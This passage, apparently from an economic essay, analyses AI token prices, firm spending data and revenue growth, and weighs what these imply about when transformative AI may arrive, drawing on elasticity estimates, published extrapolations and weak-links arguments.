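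The 3.4 percent figure is not necessarily the correct quality-adjusted rate. It would miss any improvement in models that entered at the same price as their predecessors, and a mid-range model of 2026 may do better work than the best model of 2025. The average price per token can therefore be wrong in either direction. In 2025 it understated the fall in quality-adjusted prices. In the summer of 2026 the average dropped partly because customers accepted lesser models, which exaggerates the fall in quality-adjusted prices.

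### Spending held flat while tokens rose

Ramp's customers used more tokens in August and September 2026 but spent about the same amount on them. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that this had not happened before. Total AI spending then rose by 1.65 percent in October, to a new peak. If the 21 percent fall in price covers roughly the same month, token use grew by nearly 30 percent (1.0165 ÷ 0.79 = 1.29).

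The monthly figures for the heaviest spenders are less reliable. Ramp reported that the median firm among the top 1 percent spent $7,205 per employee in August, down 9.7 percent from July, and noted that many engineers take August off. It had also just raised its July figure from about $7,400 to $8,000 because late transactions had arrived. The group's median was $10,200 in October, which Kharazian describes as a 9 percent increase. That puts September at about $9,400, 30 percent above the first estimate for August, although total token spending was flat in September. Revisions probably explain much of the gap, so the August drop may have been smaller than first reported.

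Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, while Ramp's customers held their spending flat. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) nevertheless finds a slowdown in both. Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Much of the third-quarter growth also came early in the quarter. Annualized revenue averaged $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third, and Sacra puts it at $65 billion in July. Ramp's data also exclude direct contracts with large companies and sales through cloud marketplaces, as Tunguz notes.

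Other data show much faster growth. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that average prices fell by 39 percent from October and spending rose by 8 percent. These figures are consistent with the 79 percent rise in use, since 1.79 × 0.61 is about 1.09. But the same article reports a 40 percent rise in spending in October, when Ramp found a rise of less than 2 percent. The two sources must cover very different buyers, and neither can represent the whole market.

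### Why simple elasticities come out too high

Tunguz estimates the price elasticity of demand by dividing the growth in volume by the fall in price, and gets 4.3 from Ramp's data and 6.8 from OpenRouter's. Either number would mean that price cuts raise revenue enormously, but this division is not a reliable way to measure elasticity.

The first problem is an arithmetic error. Tunguz reports that the number of tokens on Ramp's platform rose 11.1-fold, spending rose 4.7-fold and the price fell by 43 percent. But the first two figures imply that the price per token fell by 58 percent. With that correction, the same method gives 2.8.

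The larger problem is that the method credits the price cut with all the growth. If demand would have grown anyway, then

measured elasticity = true elasticity + (log growth in demand at constant prices ÷ log fall in price)

Suppose the true elasticity is 1.1, close to the estimates of Demirer and colleagues. A 58 percent price fall would then raise volume 2.6-fold. Better models, new uses and new customers would account for the remaining 4.3-fold increase, but the simple method would still give an elasticity of 2.8. The smaller the price change, the worse the error. If the price had fallen by 1 percent while volume rose 11.1-fold, the same method would give an elasticity of about 240.

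In 2025, Ramp's customers increased their token spending 13-fold, while buyers in the data Demirer and colleagues studied paid a fairly steady price per token. A lower price per token therefore can't have caused much of that growth. Kharazian reports that customer support teams' share of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 percent in June 2026 to 13.3 percent in October. These teams may have started using AI because the price of good models fell, because cheap models improved, or because someone built a support product that worked. Spending data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

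August and September are more informative. Spending was flat, so the simple method gives an elasticity of about one. If demand was also growing for other reasons, the true figure was below one, which agrees with the view of Demirer and colleagues that price cuts probably do not raise total spending in the short run. However, two summer months are limited evidence, and the causation may run partly the other way, since some firms moved to cheaper models to hold their bills steady.

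### Checking the result against token counts

The last step is to compare the estimated quantity with a direct count. The two should differ by the improvement in quality:

growth in real quantity = growth in tokens × growth in quality per token

Ramp's 13-fold rise in token spending during 2025, at a steady price per token, implies about 13 times as many tokens. Deflating the same spending by 40 percent a year gives a real quantity 22 times as large, so the average token must have become 1.7 times as good. That is plausible, because Zhu estimates that a year's improvement in the typical model was worth about 1.8 times the price to buyers. Deflating by the 13-fold threshold rate instead gives a 169-fold increase, which requires the average token to have become 13 times as good, and market prices don't support an improvement that large.

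This check has limits, because a token count can rise without anyone getting more done. Customers pay for reasoning tokens they may never see. An agent that reads a file ten times can add ten times the file's length to the count. An analyst notes in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that the number of tokens per task is rising.

Revenue also doesn't track token use where nobody pays by the token. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue with 1 million tokens as with 50 million, but the price per million is $20 in the first case and 40 cents in the second. OpenAI loses money on its consumer chatbot because it subsidizes the tokens people use, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). Free users add to the token count but not to subscription revenue, as do companies that use their own models to write code or summarize search results.

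China's official token count shows how large the gap can be. The country uses more than 140 trillion tokens a day, about 1,000 times as many as in 2024, according to Hale (2026), *'Today, the token economy is emerging'*. At the 68 cents per million that Ramp's customers paid in early September, those tokens would bring in about $35 billion a year. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Based on the annualized revenue the two American companies had reached by August, that is roughly $10 billion a year, or about 20 cents per million tokens in the official count. The comparison is rough because other Chinese firms also sell AI, but low prices, free chatbots and companies' own use could all help explain the difference.

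Sellers may eventually stop pricing by the token. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. Deflating that revenue would require an index of the price per finished job. Zhu tried to build this kind of index but could not estimate it precisely.

The number of businesses that use AI can grow much more slowly than the amount they use. In October 2026, 56.8 percent of the businesses on Ramp's platform paid for AI, up one percentage point in a month when the number of tokens grew by nearly 30 percent. Spending is also concentrated in a few firms. The median firm paid $16.32 per employee, compared with $10,200 in the top 1 percent, and Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. Even if revenue were perfectly adjusted for price changes,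 it would therefore mostly measure how heavily a small group of technology and finance companies use AI.

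## What AI revenue says about the timing of transformative AI

If AI revenue kept growing at its recent pace, it would match the size of the world economy in the early 2030s. Several forecasters have published this extrapolation. None fully believes it, and they disagree about how much weight it deserves.

### Published extrapolations

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimated what AI would earn if it did all the work that people can do from home. Labor receives about 60 percent of American GDP, and these jobs account for 46 percent of wages, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four to cover the world gives $30 trillion, which Erdil lowered to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. Erdil then calculated that the sales of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level in seven to eight years if they kept growing at their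 past rate.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, extrapolates the revenue of AI developers. If revenue starts at about $20 billion and grows 4.1-fold a year, it reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

| Forecast | Revenue extended | Threshold | Date with no slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | NVIDIA's sales | $20 trillion | 2032–33 |
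| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Leading AI developers | $100 trillion | End of 2031 |
| You and Bye, August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The world economy | About 2032 |

The choice of threshold affects the date far less than the assumption that growth won't slow. At 4.1-fold growth a year, a threshold five times lower brings the date forward by only 14 months. Erdil expects growth to slow, and in 2025 gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30 percent chance of it happening within ten. Bontadini and colleagues project that revenue from AI software and services will grow 39 percent a year, from $72 billion in 2025 to about $1.9 trillion in 2035, which is a tenth of Erdil's threshold.

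In a later update, the AI Futures Project tied revenue to capability instead of time. The leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much a company will be earning when it builds an "automated coder", an AI it would rather keep than its human programmers. They expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they assume 5- to 7-fold growth a year instead of tenfold.

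The forecasters use three methods to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one of which is based on revenue. They give the most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programming. The three methods produced similar dates, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have leaned subconsciously toward their existing views.

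Revenue was also one reason Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The main reason was faster progress on coding tests, but the update also cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release.

### From a revenue figure to a forecast

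Someone who wants to update a forecast after seeing new revenue figures can work through four steps:

1. State the hypothesis as a milestone with a date, such as "transformative AI by 2035", and the alternative, that it comes later.
2. Decide whether the hypothesis predicts money, volume, breadth of use or value to users.
3. Split the growth in revenue into price and quantity, using an index that covers the same products and dates.
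4. Estimate how probable the observation was if transformative AI comes early, and how probable if it comes late. Multiply the odds of early arrival by the ratio of the two.

The second step depends on how the forecaster thinks the transformation will happen. Erdil expects progress to accelerate only after AI has automated much of the economy, so AI should be earning huge sums before then. The AI Futures Project gives a larger role to AI that automates AI research, and a company earns no revenue from using its own models for research. Slow sales growth would therefore be stronger evidence against early arrival on Erdil's view than on the AI Futures Project's.

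The fourth step is easy to get wrong because people tend to ask only whether the news fits early arrival. Almost any growth fits early arrival, but it may fit late arrival just as well.

### Erdil's forecast after sixteen months

One hypothesis is that AI will reach Erdil's milestone, the ability to do all remote work, in 2035. His threshold comes from a wage bill, so the hypothesis predicts an amount of money, and it would be a mistake to deflate AI revenue by an AI price index before comparing the two. Splitting revenue growth into price and quantity is still a useful check, because revenue that grew only through price rises would be poor evidence that AI was doing more work. Zhu's price index fell in 2025 and then stayed roughly flat until July 2026, so revenue did not grow only through price rises.

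In the forecast of NVIDIA's sales that Erdil finds most plausible, the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, according to You and Bye, after growing 3.1-fold in a year. Under Erdil's rule, it would have reached about $25 billion by August 2026, but it reached $105 billion. This doesn't test Erdil's forecast for NVIDIA, but the large gap counts against the idea that growth slows steadily with size.

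An example with invented probabilities can illustrate how far the miss should move someone who began at Erdil's 30 percent. Suppose that revenue of at least $100 billion by August 2026 had a 40 percent chance if AI will do all remote work by 2035, and a 20 percent chance if it won't. Reaching that revenue is then twice as likely under early arrival, so the odds double from 3:7 to 6:7, and the probability rises from 30 to 46 percent. Under the same assumptions, revenue below $100 billion would have lowered the probability to 24 percent, and a forecaster who wouldn't have made that reduction shouldn't make the increase either.

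Learning that the real quantity of AI also grew several-fold raises the probability of early arrival by little more than one percentage point. Given the revenue figures, that growth was very likely in both cases, say 95 percent under early arrival and 90 percent under late arrival.

The two-to-one ratio for revenue is a guess, but history suggests it shouldn't be much larger. Erdil points out that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and then grew about a tenth as fast. Revenue can therefore boom for a decade without a transformation soon following. You and Bye describe growth as a series of S-curves, each starting when models become good enough for a new kind of work. ChatGPT increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold the next year. Coding agents may have produced another surge in 2026.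 The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again, though You and Bye warn that the figures are too rough to take literally.

The next table shows how much the forecast depends on the slowdown. It gives the time revenue would take to reach $20 trillion, starting from $105 billion and threefold annual growth.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
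|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| 10% | 7.3 |
| 20% | 12.5 |
| 30% | 25 |
| 50% (revenue grows in a straight line) | 170 |

At the revenue of August 2026, a mild slowdown in the exponential trend gives a date in the 2030s. Erdil's argument that the exact rate isn't important, because any slowdown means a wait of several decades, therefore no longer holds. The data so far can't distinguish a mild slowdown from a severe one.

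The $20 trillion threshold could also be much too high. If AI did all remote work for 3 percent of what people charge, the typical share on METR's software tasks, it would earn only $600 billion. Erdil expects a much smaller discount on the last jobs to be automated. He argues that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. Revenue at full automation could fall anywhere between $600 billion and $20 trillion, and a company could also earn $600 billion without automating all remote work.

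### The case that revenue understates progress

Because prices are falling, revenue may understate growth in AI use as much as it did for computing, and users keep most of the benefit. Competition can widen the gap between revenue and that benefit. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's update noted that capability could rise without limit while several equally good developers drove down each other's revenue.

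AI companies' use of their own models is a stronger argument, because it could bring transformative AI early without showing up in sales figures. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported speedup from AI in their coding rose from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in about seven months. Kokotajlo suspects that employees exaggerate, and puts the true figure at about 2-fold. A study by METR found a speedup of between 1.04- and 1.2-fold, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If AI research speeds up first and the rest of the economy follows, these estimates matter more than revenue, but they are much less precise.

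As prices fall, revenue understates the growth in AI use, but this hidden growth is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive because much of it is in low-value tasks. Hidden gains in research would be stronger evidence, but a price index can't measure them because nobody buys the research output.

### The case that revenue is about right

If the last unit of AI work is worth only what it costs, as Nordhaus argued for computing, revenue is the right weight for the gain from a further small fall in price. Adding up the small steps gives

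yearly gain as a share of the economy ≈ AI's share of spending × log fall in price

According to You and Bye, AI revenue is about one-thousandth of the world economy. If quality-adjusted prices fall by Zhu's figure of 0.51 a year in logs, the gain is about 0.05 percent of world output a year. Even the 13-fold annual fall in threshold prices would raise the gain to only 0.26 percent. If AI took a tenth of world spending, the slower decline would be worth 5 percent a year, enough to transform the economy within a generation. So the size of AI revenue matters far more than the choice of deflator, and AI's share of the economy would have to grow about a hundredfold to reach a tenth.

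Erdil found a similar lack of leverage in revenue per chip. In April 2025 the AI industry was earning about $10,000 a year per H100 (then a standard high-end AI chip) or equivalent, which is close to world output per person. The figure had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT's launch, even though models had improved enormously, because revenue had grown in step with the supply of chips. Erdil concludes that AI systems were not yet vastly more productive than ordinary workers.

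Applying this formula to revenue would understate AI's eventual effect for two reasons. The formula counts the saving to people who buy AI but not the benefit to everyone else if AI helps someone discover a drug or a better battery. It also describes what buyers want today, before most firms have reorganized their work around AI. This is still the most useful of the three readings for a forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy mainly by doing a growing share of its paid work.

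### The case that revenue overstates progress

Investors are covering part of AI companies' costs. The Decoder, citing an analysis by The Information, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together burn through more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. They must also share revenue with cloud companies, including 20 percent of OpenAI's with Microsoft until 2030. If investors' money ran out, prices might rise and some customers would leave.

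Some of the spending is also circular. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Such deals inflate the revenue of cloud companies and chipmakers more than that of AI developers, so NVIDIA's sales are a riskier basis for Erdil's extrapolation than they first appear. Chip sales also reflect what buyers hope to earn later. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. From then on, the companies would have to fund more of the growth in chip purchases from borrowing or savings.

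AI developers' own revenue is less exposed, but it can still be distorted. Another comment on the AI Futures Project's update argues that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from corporate trials and from computing deals financed by the sellers. If so, revenue could keep growing while capability stands still. Start-ups that spend investors' money on AI have the same effect.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the boom doesn't rest mainly on subsidized prices. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's second-quarter revenue was about 15 times that of a year earlier, and that it made a profit by an adjusted measure of operating income. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue. Raising prices by 3 or 4 percent would have covered the loss if customers had stayed. Circular spending can't explain most of the growth either. If half of the $105 billion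 disappeared, the remaining $52 billion would still be eight times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at the start of 2025.

### What the computer record can test

The quantity of computing rose 3,000-fold from 1978 to 2017, but growth on the scale of the industrial revolution did not follow. A hundredfold rise in AI volume is therefore likely even if transformative AI is decades away, so seeing such a rise barely changes the odds that transformative AI is near.

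Revenue and volume together are more informative than volume alone:

| Revenue | Real volume | Likely explanation | What it suggests about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising fast | Rising fast | Better models and new uses attract money faster than price cuts reduce it | Moderate evidence for early arrival, though the internet boom looked similar |
| Rising fast | Rising slowly | Quality-adjusted prices are rising because of scarce chips or weak competition | Little, unless buyers keep paying for work that nothing else can do |
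| Flat | Rising fast | Price cuts offset the extra use, as with computers after 2000 | Weak evidence for late arrival, since AI may be filling up its existing uses |
| Flat | Rising slowly | Models have stopped improving, or customers have run out of uses | Stronger evidence for late arrival, unless developers are keeping their best models for research |

AI developers' sales in the first half of 2026 belong in the top row. If tokens are a rough guide to volume, Ramp's customers briefly moved to the third row in August and September, when they used more tokens for about the same money.

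Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* why even universal adoption of generative AI may not raise productivity growth permanently. Their example is the electric light bulb, which made workplaces safer and more productive. Productivity growth rose while firms were installing bulbs, then returned to its old rate once every workplace had them, though output per hour stayed higher.

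A general-purpose technology, such as the electric dynamo, can do more because it keeps improving and leads people to invent new products and reorganize their work. The dynamo let factory owners place machines where they suited the work instead of along a central drive shaft. A "method of invention", such as the microscope, can also do more because it makes research more productive. Baily and colleagues find substantial evidence that generative AI is both, but they expect the gains to take a long time to arrive.

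Their list of general-purpose technologies also includes the computer and the internet, so AI would have to differ from those two in some way to be transformative. It might speed up research much more than computers did, or replace human labor in nearly all kinds of work, whereas computers replaced it in some and raised demand for it in others.

### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give a reason to doubt that replacing labor in many tasks would be enough. In their "weak links" argument, as Bontadini and colleagues explain it, production combines many tasks, and a firm can't make up for too little of one by doing more of another. Their example is a video of people dancing, which requires both dancers and software, so the studio would still need dancers even if AI wrote the software for free.

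The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A hypothetical economy shows how much this elasticity matters. Half of its costs go to tasks that AI takes over and half to tasks that people still do. AI multiplies the output of its half, while the output of the human half stays the same.

| Output of the automated half | Total output if elasticity is 0.5 | Total output if elasticity is 2 |
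|---|---|---|
| 10 times the start | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.00 times | 2,550 times |

With the low elasticity, raising the volume of AI work from 100-fold to 10,000-fold adds only 1 percent to total output, because the human tasks have become the bottleneck. If workers moved out of the automated half and doubled the output of the human tasks, the limit on total output would rise from 2 to 4 times the starting level. Automating more tasks also raises the limit. If AI took over tasks that made up 90 percent of costs, total output could rise tenfold even if nobody changed jobs. The timing of transformative AI therefore depends much more on the share of tasks that AI can do than on how much AI work people buy.

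Because of weak links, revenue can also understate AI's effect on output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a 100-fold rise in AI output, the automated share of spending falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, even though total output nearly doubles. A small AI industry could therefore exist alongside a large one-time gain in output. Farming similarly became so productive that its share of the economy dwindled.

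If AI could do every task, no human bottleneck would remain. People who expect another computer revolution and people who expect something much larger disagree mainly about whether this will happen. Bontadini and colleagues add that coordinating tasks is itself a task, and AI may learn to do it. Firms may also find new ways to combine tasks, as Amazon did when it sold goods without shops. We can't tell from past data how easily future kinds of firms will get around today's bottlenecks.

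### Falling prices and AI's share of income

Bontadini and colleagues propose watching two signs of diffusion together. One is the rental price of AI capital, meaning what a firm pays to use a given amount of AI for a period. The other is the share of income that goes to the owners of that capital. A falling price shows that AI producers are becoming more efficient and gives other firms a reason to adopt. The income share indicates how far AI is replacing labor or working alongside it. In their model,

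AI income ÷ labor income is proportional to (wage ÷ AI rental price)^(σ − 1)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor. Suppose the rental price halves relative to wages. If σ is 1.5, firms use 2.8 times as much AI per worker, and AI's income rises by 41 percent relative to labor's. If σ is 0.4, they still use 32 percent more AI per worker, but its relative income falls by 34 percent. Volume rises in both cases, so only the income share separates them.

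The rental price should cover the owner's required return, wear and obsolescence, and any fall in the asset's price, but the draft's formula subtracts the rate of price decline instead of adding it. For a $100 asset with a 5 percent return, 20 percent depreciation and a price falling 38.5 percent a year relative to other prices, the formula gives a rent of minus $13.50 instead of $63.50. This error doesn't affect the draft's price index, which directly tracks what customers pay for AI services.

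AI's share of income is hard to measure because most firms rent AI through the cloud. Suppose a firm pays $700 in wages, earns $10 from AI software it owns and spends $40 on rented AI. If national accountants treat the $40 as a running cost, AI's income appears to be 1.4 percent of labor's. Counting the rental raises it to 7.1 percent. The $40 also inflates the AI supplier's income, so AI use looks more concentrated in the AI industry than it is.

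In American data up to 2024, software capital's share of income rose sharply from 2017. Much of the rise was in industries that produce software, and digital capital's share grew only modestly in other industries. Adding cloud payments raises that share appreciably, but the payments cover all cloud services, not only AI. The overall pattern is consistent with a technology spreading slowly outside the industry that makes it.

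Using data from nine industries in 12 countries for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019, Bontadini and colleagues estimated σ at 0.54 between capital and labor and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. They then simulated a 10 percent annual fall in the price of computers, software and communications equipment. The share of costs going to these inputs fell from about 4 percent to zero within 30 years, and labor's share rose. The share reached zero partly because their equations subtract a fixed amount from it for each percentage fall in price. The direction of the change is more informative, and it is consistent with the weak-links argument.

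All of these data predate the spread of generative AI through business, and they exclude the information industry, which includes software. They describe how firms used tools that could do a limited range of tasks. If AI can replace people across most tasks, σ could rise above one, and AI's income share would then grow as its price fell, including in industries that only use AI. A forecaster who expects transformative AI to arrive early through broad automation should predict this combination of falling prices and a rising income share. Computers spread for decades without producing it on a scale that transformed the economy, so seeing it across many industries would be much stronger evidence for early arrival than another hundredfold rise in tokens.
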